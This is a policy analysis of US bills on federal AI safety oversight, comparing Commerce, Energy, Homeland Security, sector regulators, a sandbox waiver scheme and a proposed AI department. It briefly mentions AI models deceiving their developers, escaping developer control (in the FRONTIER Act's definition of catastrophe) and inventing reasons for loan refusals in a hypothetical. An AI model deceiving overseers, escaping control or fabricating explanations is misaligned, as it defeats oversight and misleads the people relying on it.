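The House Science text would keep the centre purely voluntary and give its director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Developers could sign agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations, which would go beyond the unclassified work the centre leads now. The text would also have the centre define which AI systems it covers. The 16 June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have let the centre do this without other agencies. The substitute, dated six days later, would require it to coordinate with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA.

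The committee did not settle the centre's funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the cap on experts. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, promised to work on the figure before the bill went further.

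The text also allows, but does not require, the Secretary to study whether the centre should leave NIST, either by joining another Commerce agency or by becoming one itself. The study would also cover the centre's legal authority and funding, but it would not have to consider moving the centre to Energy or Homeland Security. The Secretary would have to send the study to two congressional committees within 30 days of finishing it.

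A statute would protect the centre from closure, but neither text would solve the problem of the missing reports. Under the House Science text, the director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. The draft would require periodic summaries of audit findings across companies, but would not require the centre to publish its own tests of a particular model.

Both texts also protect the information companies give the centre. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it describes. This makes developers more likely to be candid, but if a voluntary test revealed a serious danger, officials could know about it and be unable to use the result to regulate. The rule is especially awkward in the draft because the centre would also refer audit findings for enforcement. A developer could argue that the protection covers its audit reports, though the sponsors are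 very unlikely to have intended that.

### A new office with power to make rules

When the sponsors turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act, they moved the main powers from the centre's director to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under the bill Obernolte introduced in the House in July, the Secretary of Commerce would choose this official. The Secretary could fill the job quickly, but the Senate would have no vote. Under secretaries usually need Senate confirmation, and a court might decide that the Constitution requires it for an official with this much power.

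The July text authorises no appropriation and charges fees only for registration. The sponsors dropped the $100 million and the broad cost-recovery fees that were in their June draft, but kept a demanding set of duties. Commerce could probably start with existing money and staff from CAISSI, and Congress could appropriate more later. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would struggle to meet that deadline if the first months were spent looking for a budget.

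Trahan's November revision would instead create an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary, whom the Senate would have to confirm. Senators could question a nominee about ties to AI companies and refuse one who seemed unqualified. But from January a Democratic Senate would be considering a Republican president's nominee, and disagreement between the two could easily delay the appointment for months. Once confirmed, the assistant secretary would still have little protection, since a president can normally dismiss such an official at will.

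### Energy

The Department of Energy has far more scientific capacity than Commerce. It owns or funds 17 national laboratories. Three of these, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, look after the country's nuclear weapons, and thousands of people at those three hold security clearances. In 2025 the department had the three fastest supercomputers on the Top500, the standard public ranking, though the largest AI companies have much bigger data centres for training models.

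The Department of Energy is a natural place to test whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Most of the knowledge needed to judge the chatbot's answers is classified, so a tester without clearance could not tell a harmless reply from a dangerous one. The department's nuclear security agency has already worked with Anthropic on this problem. Energy's laboratories also employ biologists, chemists and cybersecurity specialists. These specialists know less about how commercial AI systems behave, such as whether a model would deceive its developer.

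The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would add a mandatory testing programme to the Department of Energy's laboratories. The June draft and the House Science text would only have the centre at Commerce consult the Secretary of Energy. That arrangement has some precedent in the task force on national security testing that the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024, which included the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories.

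The Department of Energy has some experience of enforcement, mostly through efficiency standards for appliances, but it is primarily a research department. Its Genesis Mission aims to use AI to speed up science, and in December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations to work on the mission, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The programme's first awards could involve hundreds of research teams, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. If the Secretary of Energy had to hold back a new model, he might delay a tool that his own laboratories wanted.

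### Homeland Security

Homeland Security has the strongest enforcement tradition of the three departments. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, the department's Transportation Security Administration took less than a month to order pipeline companies to report cyber incidents. That speed makes the department a reasonable choice for issuing emergency orders, a power the Lieu-Moran bill would add.

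Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, can order civilian federal agencies to fix their computers, but it deals with private companies mostly through advice and voluntary cooperation. Its one substantial inspection programme, for security at high-risk chemical plants, ended in July 2023 because Congress let the law behind it expire. The programme ended despite support from both parties and much of the industry, which is a warning about the expiry dates in the bills for the AI centre.

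CISA has also shrunk, from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the end of the year. Homeland Security reassigned some of the remaining staff to immigration enforcement. For fiscal 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut almost $500 million from CISA's budget of about $3 billion. Even so, CISA remains much larger than Commerce's AI centre, and its staff know the power companies, hospitals and banks that an AI-assisted attack would hit. But CISA has less experience than the centre in testing models, and any new duties would compete with its existing work.

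Homeland Security also has a biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which could help assess models that can provide dangerous information about pathogens. But most of the department's roughly 260,000 employees work on borders, airports, disasters and the coast. A Secretary has many emergencies to deal with, and AI would rarely be the most urgent until something had gone wrong.

### Whether Commerce has enough people

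Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the Commerce centre in fiscal 2026. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much, according to ABC News. The centre's web page gives no headcount, but if an employee costs around $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Staff on loan may add to that, but the centre would still be far smaller than a single large AI developer.

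The gap with established safety regulators is just as wide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has roughly 2,800 employees and a budget of nearly $1 billion a year, most of which it recovers from the companies it regulates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had about 770 employees at the start of 2025 and lost more than a quarter of them within months. An AI regulator could be smaller, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while there are dozens of nuclear plants and millions of cars. But even the $100 million in the June draft would be about a tenth of the nuclear commission's budget, and the House Science text would provide a fiftieth.

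NIST might lend the centre some help, but its own funding and staffing have been unsteady. The administration requested $831.9 million for fiscal 2026, a cut of about $628 million, or 43 percent, according to the Department of Commerce's *NIST NTIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). CIO Dive noted concerns that the proposed cuts and the departure of key staff would weaken the agency. Congress largely rejected the deep cuts to federal science, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but the staff who had already left did not necessarily return.

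A bigger centre has support in both parties and in the industry. In a June letter about CAISI, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote that the country's public and private capacity to evaluate frontier AI would become more critical as more industries adopted it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. This is somewhat unusual for a company the centre tests, though a well-staffed centre would be less likely to delay a release for months.

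One way around the federal pay scale would be to employ staff outside the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that Commerce's AI work needs. It recommends a laboratory that Commerce would sponsor and an outside organisation would run. Most of Energy's laboratories work this way, and their staff are not federal employees. A laboratory would give Commerce some of Energy's strengths, but it would take time to build and need far more than $10 million a year.

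### Starting sooner, and under whose control

The main argument for using an existing department is that it could start sooner. Commerce has agreements with five leading developers, officials who know the companies' safety teams, and working procedures for receiving sensitive models. A new agency would have to find offices, hire a general counsel and set up secure computers before it tested anything. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though it took over staff and powers from older agencies. The AI developers released several generations of models in the past year.

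Commerce's head start is real but smaller than it looks, because its centre has no permanent director and perhaps a few dozen staff, and would still have to do most of the hiring. The head start would help most with work the centre already does, such as voluntary testing, and least with licensing and enforcement, which would be new to it.

Critics of existing departments reply that a regulator should not also be a promoter. The best example is from the Department of Energy's own history. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The promotional work became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. One advantage of the combined commission was that its inspectors could draw on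 the country's best nuclear scientists. Commerce could not give AI inspectors the same help, because the best AI researchers work for the companies.

Proposals for a new department try to avoid this conflict. Congress could reduce the conflict within Commerce by keeping the AI office separate from the trade and procurement offices, though they would all still answer to the same Secretary.

Political control is the harder problem. ABC News reports that some critics fear the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the head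 of the White House task force, seeking a more coordinated approach to AI safety. The senators evidently thought the White House was making the decisions.

The June draft and the House Science text would both give the centre's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. But the Secretary would still appoint the director, with no fixed term and no limit on the reasons for dismissal, so a president who disliked a test result could have the director replaced, as he can today. Congress could discourage this by requiring the centre to publish its results, or send them to the relevant committees within a few days, before anyone at the White House had time to object.

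## Rules by sector regulators or by one central body

The bills that would give powers to Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security mainly cover AI models themselves. Most people will encounter those models in products that other federal agencies already regulate, such as medical scanners, cars and bank loan software. Congress has to decide how much of AI safety regulation to leave to those agencies.

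There are three main designs. A sectoral design has each regulator apply its own statute to AI, and Congress extends the statute where it falls short. A split design has one body oversee the underlying models while the sector agencies oversee their uses. A single-department design has one new department oversee both. Most of the Commerce bills fit the split design, as does the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, a bill from the previous Congress that would have put the office in Commerce.

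### What sector regulators have done so far

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. In 2022 Congress let manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, which suits software that they keep retraining.

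The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand crash reports and order recalls, but it does not approve cars before sale. In 2021 it told companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Two years later, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the agency. It recalled 950 vehicles and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The agency's authority for the reporting requirement, recall and penalty came from a 1966 vehicle safety law.

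The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to being a general AI regulator, because its statute bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC also has authority over the developers of general models, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. But the FTC mostly acts after harm occurs, and it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. When it writes rules on unfair practices, it must also follow a slower procedure than ordinary notice and comment.

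Financial regulators have a more mixed record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in 2022 that they must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal even if a complex algorithm made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 in 2024 for false claims about their use of AI. In 2023 the SEC also proposed a rule against software that steers investors towards whatever benefits the firm, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

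Enforcement therefore depends heavily on who runs an agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. In April 2025 the CFPB's leaders tried to dismiss roughly 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, and the dispute went to court. Even with a good statute, an agency with 200 employees would struggle to check how thousands of lenders use AI.

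### One model in a hospital and a bank

Suppose a developer trains a general model and sells access to it. A medical company uses the model in software that checks chest scans for collapsed lungs, and a lender uses it to assess loan applications. The developer then releases an update that makes the model worse at indicating uncertainty. The scan software starts to miss some collapsed lungs, and the loan software starts to give made-up reasons for refusing applicants.

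If only sector agencies regulated AI, the FDA could act against the medical company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law counts a component as part of a device, but the FDA normally holds the maker of the finished device responsible. The company would have to show that the update fell within its approved plan for changes, or seek a new clearance.

The CFPB or a banking regulator could act against the lender. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, and an invented reason does not meet that requirement. The CFPB also has some authority over companies that provide services to lenders. But support services of a kind sold to businesses in general are exempt from that authority, and the developer would probably claim the exemption.

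Each agency could therefore correct the company in its own field, but neither would clearly have the power to order the developer to repair the model. The agencies might not realise they were looking at the same fault. The FTC could act if the developer had misled its customers. The developer would also have a commercial reason to fix the problem if its customers noticed it.

A split design would add a regulator for the developer, though this may not help with errors in medicine or lending. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of property damage. Missed diagnoses scattered across many hospitals would not meet that definition, nor would wrongly refused loans. The new regulator would mainly work on dangers such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, which the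 FDA and the CFPB have no authority to address in the developer's model.

A department with authority over every sector could treat the update as a single fault and order the developer to withdraw it. But to spot the fault, it would need staff who understand lung scans and credit law, and most of the government's experts on those subjects work for existing agencies.

| Problem | Sector agencies only | Model regulator plus sector agencies | One department for everything |
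|---|---|---|---|
| Scan software misses collapsed lungs | FDA acts against the medical company | FDA acts against the medical company | Department acts against either company |
| Loan software invents reasons | CFPB or a banking regulator acts against the lender | CFPB or a banking regulator acts against the lender | Department acts against the lender or the developer |
| Ordinary fault in the underlying model | No clear authority, except the FTC over deception | Depends on the statute; probably outside the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risks | Department orders a repair |
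| Model helps to make a biological weapon | No sector agency has clear authority over the model | Model regulator acts against the developer | Department acts against the developer |

Some uses would still fall outside the product regulators' authority. If a doctor pasted a scan into an ordinary chatbot, the FDA would have little to regulate, because it does not oversee medical practice and the developer did not market the chatbot as a medical device.

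### The White House framework of March 2026

The Trump administration favours leaving AI rules to sector regulators. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short list of recommendations for legislation, advises Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely instead on existing regulators with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. The framework does not name those regulators, though DHInsights, a digital health publication, includes the FDA among them.

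The administration has promoted the same idea abroad. Forkast News reported that all 20 G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles in early September, which advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, co-hosted the meeting and argued that policymakers need not treat each new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

The framework addresses frontier models only briefly. It recommends that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what these models can do, and that they consult developers when planning for any concerns. It does not recommend that Congress let those agencies make binding rules. It also recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. If Congress followed all of this advice, neither the states nor a new federal body could make rules for how companies develop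 models, and existing agencies have little authority over development.

It is unclear which bills the framework rules out. A new Office of AI Security inside Commerce could count as a new rulemaking body, because it would write rules that no one writes now. Its supporters could reply that Commerce is an existing department. The question does not arise for the House Science Committee's bill, which would give Commerce's testing centre no regulatory power.

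The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* that the framework also does not explain how existing agencies should coordinate enforcement, and does not address discrimination by AI systems. Both omissions would matter to the lender in the example. Several agencies already enforce fair-lending law, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed to stop treating lending practices as discriminatory merely because of their unequal effects.

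### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

The March framework also recommends "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules. Sen. Ted Cruz had already written a bill to create one for the whole government. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, for a waiver of federal rules that hinder an AI product. The process would work as follows:

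1. The company names each rule it wants the government to waive or change, describes the benefits and risks, and explains how it would reduce the risks.
2. The White House office has 14 days to send the application to every agency whose rules it affects.
3. Each agency has 90 days to decide, and may ask for 30 more. It weighs the benefits against risks to health and safety, risks of economic damage, and risks of unfair or deceptive practices.
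4. If an agency misses the deadline, the director of the White House office presumes that it does not object.
5. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who can approve the waiver if he thinks the company has answered the agency's concerns.
6. The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks, and must report any harm within 72 hours.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for up to ten years in total. During that time the agencies could not punish the company for breaking the waived rules as long as it followed the agreement. Consumers could still sue for damages. Each year the director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and the bill would set up a fast procedure for voting on them.

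The waivers would cover agencies' rules and guidance, but not the statutes behind them. The lender in the example could ask for a waiver of the CFPB's requirement that it keep loan applications for 25 months. It would still have to tell applicants why it refused them, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires it. The medical company could ask for a waiver of the FDA's quality control rules, but not of the basic requirement to get a device authorised, which is in the statute.

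The bill defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", so a wrongly refused mortgage would probably not count. The CFPB would instead have to object that the practice was unfair or deceptive.

Cruz mainly argues that old rules block useful products. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says the bill would let developers launch new technologies without "outdated or inflexible federal rules" holding them back. This complaint is fair for some rules, such as a regulation that assumes a human driver and so may require a steering wheel that a driverless car does not need. Cruz also told a hearing that a sandbox is "not a free pass", according to Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*.

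The law firm Steptoe describes the programme as government-wide enforcement discretion and notes in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI* that earlier American proposals for AI sandboxes covered particular agencies and sectors. Rep. French Hill and Sen. Mike Rounds reintroduced one such bill in 2025, which would have financial regulators set up their own "innovation labs" where firms could test AI. Banking regulators would still make the final decisions on banking under that approach, whereas a White House official could overrule the FDA on a medical risk under Cruz's bill.

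Critics fear that the White House would use that power to reward its friends. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, warned of "sweetheart" deals for companies that donate to Trump, according to Aggregoctt's *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. The bill offers some protection by requiring the director to publish the criteria for assessing risks and give Congress all the application materials each year. It would also let any company apply to use a waiver that the director proposed himself. But a waiver that one company won would not automatically cover its competitors, and large companies can more easily pay lawyers to prepare applications.

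The bill would give no agency new power over safety, and it could weaken powers that other bills would create. It would allow waivers even of rules that a statute expressly requires, so if Congress enacted both this bill and the FRONTIER Act as written, a developer could ask the White House to waive Commerce's rules under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could prevent this by exempting those rules.

The SANDBOX Act has made little progress, even though Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, to which it was referred in September 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* listed that referral as the latest action.

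Other bills instruct a single agency. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, from Rep. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the FDA had authorised it and state law allowed it. The Senate text of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Secretary of Energy 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. The testing programme behind that recommendation would have to consider options as drastic as nationalising AI development. Congress would then decide which agency, if any, should write the rules.

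### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks and create a new cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, with an expert advisory board. Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

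The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

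This would give the new department more power over developers than the Commerce bills would give the Commerce Department, but the new department would not necessarily replace the sector agencies. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists its tasks as monitoring frontier systems and supervising the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary does not describe moving oversight of medical devices or lending to the department. In the example, the developer would need the new department's approval, while the medical company would still need the FDA's and might also need a charter.

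The case for a separate department is that AI safety would be its main job and its secretary would sit in the cabinet. Casar argues that no other industry operates under voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill.

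The strongest practical objection to a new AI department is the time it would take to set up. Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, opened in January 2003, about two months after President Bush signed the act creating it, but it took most of its staff from 22 existing agencies and offices. An AI department would inherit few people besides those at the Commerce Department's small testing centre.

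Tying the pause to staffing would also give members of Congress who wanted a longer pause a reason to refuse to fund the department, and a president who wanted a shorter one a reason to hire quickly and issue weak rules.

Others object that the department would have to enforce too broad a ban. The bill would prohibit any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and the first one listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can automate research. If they are right, the department would first have to remove products that people already use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called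 for "a more measured approach".

The bill is very unlikely to become law under President Trump. The White House has advised against any new AI rulemaking body. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects AI legislation will have to survive a presidential veto. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and thinks it might attract some Republicans.

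### Expertise against gaps

Supporters of sector regulation point out that the same error can be trivial in one use and fatal in another. A model that is wrong 5 percent of the time may be fine for suggesting films but not for finding collapsed lungs. FDA reviewers know which errors harm patients, and a general AI regulator would have to learn this or ask them. Sector regulators also have inspectors, complaint systems, penalties and statutes that courts have interpreted for decades, so they could start work on a new AI product immediately.

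The usual objection to relying on sector regulators is that every agency would need its own AI engineers, who are scarce and expensive. The agencies have also been losing staff. In March 2025, the administration announced plans to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA alone. A central body could test each model once and lend its engineers to the sector agencies, which would cost less than having five agencies examine the same system.

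Splitting the work can create conflicts too. If a central regulator found a security flaw and ordered the developer to patch its model within days, the patch could change how the scan software performed. The medical company would then have to choose between running an unsafe model and running a version that the FDA had not reviewed. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes would help, but only if the company had foreseen that kind of change. To deal with this, Congress could require developers to warn medical companies before an update and to keep the old version available for a while.

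Inconsistent definitions are another drawback. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be "advanced" under the Sanders-Casar bill but would not be a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act. Trump's June order sets its threshold by hacking ability, and the FDA gives more weight to a product's intended use than to the computing power behind it. Some of these differences are sensible because the laws deal with different dangers. They become a problem when a company has to run similar tests several times and report the results in different forms.

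Having many regulators protects against the failure of any one of them. If the head of a single AI department decided not to enforce the law, nobody else in the federal government could make up for it. With several agencies, a weak CFPB does not stop the FDA from recalling a device. This protection helps little with the most dangerous AI abilities, because no sector agency has clear authority over them.

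The split design seems the best of the three, since the central body would oversee the models without having to learn medicine and banking. It is weakest at handling ordinary faults that spread from one model into many products. Congress could address these by letting the central body order repairs when a sector agency reported a serious fault, and by requiring it to share relevant test results with the sector agencies. The House Science Committee's limits on the use of developers' information would make this sharing much less useful, since the FDA might learn of a fault from the central body and then need to prove it again from other evidence.

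Different congressional committees oversee the FDA, the financial regulators and Commerce, and each has reason to favour the agencies it knows, which complicates the choice. Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, citing the New York Times, that disputes between committees were slowing AI legislation in late November.

### A commission first

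Zoë Baird, a former technology adviser to the Secretary of Commerce, thinks Congress should study the question before choosing a permanent structure. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. The commission would have six months to produce a first report.

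The commission would consider what the federal government should do and what capacity it needs, how to hold developers and users of AI responsible, how companies and agencies should share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird wants the commission to say plainly how the government should evaluate AI risks and how fast officials could build that capacity.

In April 2023, Sen. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the *Assuring Safe, Secure, Ethical, and Stable Systems for AI Act*, which would have set up a task force on how the government should organise its oversight of AI. Congress did not enact it.

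Baird's main precedents are the commission that reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War and the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The second led to major legislation, but the process took just over two years. Congress created the commission in November 2002, the commission reported in July 2004, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that December. Baird points out that a private task force began work earlier and had a detailed plan within six months, and that agencies started to use the plan before Congress acted.

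Congress created an earlier commission on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in 2018. Its final report came out in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A new commission would have to work much faster to avoid describing models that developers had already replaced.

A commission could also give members of Congress an excuse to wait. Baird tries to avoid this by calling for some measures immediately, including government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies. Those measures would still need an agency to run them, so Congress would have to choose one, at least temporarily, before the commission reported.

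## What the statute fixes and what the agency decides

Congress would also have to decide how much detail to write into the law, whichever agency it chose. The FRONTIER Act would define which developers it covers and what counts as a catastrophe, and would leave a new Under Secretary of Commerce to decide what a safety plan must contain. Rep. Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow", which is fair for the definitions, since the Under Secretary could barely change them. The description is less accurate for the private inspectors, because the bill allows any rule "reasonably necessary" to run their licensing system.

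The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives divides the work like this:

| Subject | Fixed by Congress | Left to the Under Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Whether to raise that number |
| Developers | Minimum revenue and AI spending for two higher tiers | Whether to raise those amounts |
| Danger | Definition of catastrophic risk | Nothing |
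| Standard of safety | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Minimum requirements for assessments that apply the standard |
| Safety plans | Nine topics | Minimum content on each topic |
| Private inspectors | Independence from the AI industry; grounds for losing a licence | Conflict-of-interest rules and application procedures |
| Changes to a model | General definition of a "substantial modification" | Criteria for applying it |
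| Deadlines | 180 days for three sets of rules | Timing of optional rules, such as those on redactions |

### Who is covered

The lowest tier includes any company that has trained or started training a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft set a minimum revenue even for this tier, but the July text does not. These companies would mainly have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

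A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It would need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It would need a licensed inspector in addition to the plan and audit. Affiliated companies count together, so a developer could not avoid these requirements by splitting itself up.

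Because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a start-up that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and not need a safety plan. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that otherwise strongly supports the bill, wants meeting either condition to be enough to put a company in the top tier. The Under Secretary could not make that change, because the bill would only let her raise the dollar amounts.

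Congress would also limit the catastrophes that count to those in which a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Specialised biology models would probably fall outside the act, because a frontier model must be trained on broad data and designed for general use. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the Under Secretary could not add such a threshold.

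### What the rules would settle

The FRONTIER Act would require each safety plan to cover nine topics, including how the developer decides that an ability is dangerous and how it protects its model weights from theft. A company could cover all nine in a few vague pages. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes this problem under California's law, where xAI complied with a "barebones" plan and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the federal act, the Under Secretary could require more detail. For example, every plan might have to name the tests the developer uses to check whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the results that would stop a release. The Under Secretary would have to review these requirements every year.

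The rules on modifications would decide how often developers had to report, because a developer would have to publish a new report before releasing a substantially modified model, and AI companies change their products constantly. The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes a new risk assessment necessary, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. Letting a chatbot run programs on a user's computer would probably qualify. It is less clear whether further training that made the model better at chemistry would, because that changes the model but not obviously how the developer deploys it. If the Under Secretary set the threshold too low, companies would have to publish a report for every small update, but too high a threshold would let them add dangerous abilities without one.

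### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The bill's standard of safety is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. One way to write this is:

*sum of (probability × value) over the benefits > sum of (probability × harm) over the catastrophes*

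The probabilities on the right are those that remain after the safeguards are in place. To apply the test, someone would have to estimate how likely each kind of catastrophe is, how many people it would kill, and what the model's benefits are worth, then express lives and money in the same unit. Federal agencies do this routinely. The Department of Transportation, for example, recently valued preventing one death at a little over $13 million.

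Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $30 billion and its only catastrophic risk is a pathogen release that would kill 100,000 people. At $13 million per death, the harm is $1.3 trillion, so the model passes only if the chance of that release is below about 2.3 percent. An inspector who estimated the chance at 1 percent would approve the safeguards, and one who estimated it at 5 percent would reject them. No one has a reliable way to choose between those estimates, because no AI model has caused such an event.

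In the example, the test would accept a 1 percent chance of 100,000 deaths, and it could accept a higher chance from a more useful model. The bill does not specify whose benefits count. Once the benefits outweighed the risk, the test would not require a further safeguard, even a cheap one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals instead set a ceiling on risk. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, however much electricity it produces. A ceiling for AI would need the same uncertain probabilities, but a developer could not meet it by predicting larger profits or more medical discoveries.

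The Environmental Protection Agency had trouble with a similar balancing test in a 1976 law on toxic chemicals, which required it to weigh the benefits of restricting a substance against the costs. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, a danger already documented by decades of medical evidence. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly compared the alternatives.

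Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would let AI companies perform this analysis themselves when they decide whether to release a risky model. For the largest companies, a licensed inspector would check the reasoning. For other large developers, the yearly auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own plan. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the inspectors' assessments, so she could make the analysis more consistent by telling inspectors how to estimate the probabilities, but she could not replace the test.

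### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary would have to review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years, and could raise it by regulation but never lower it. This fits poorly with the bill's criteria, which would have her include the models that present catastrophic risk and take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". As hardware gets cheaper, more companies with harmless models will be able to afford 10^26 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But as algorithms get more efficient, a dangerous model will need fewer operations, and she could not lower the threshold in response.

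If, for example, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that first took 10^26 operations would take a ninth of that, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. Another company could then train an equally dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer, so the act would not apply to that company.

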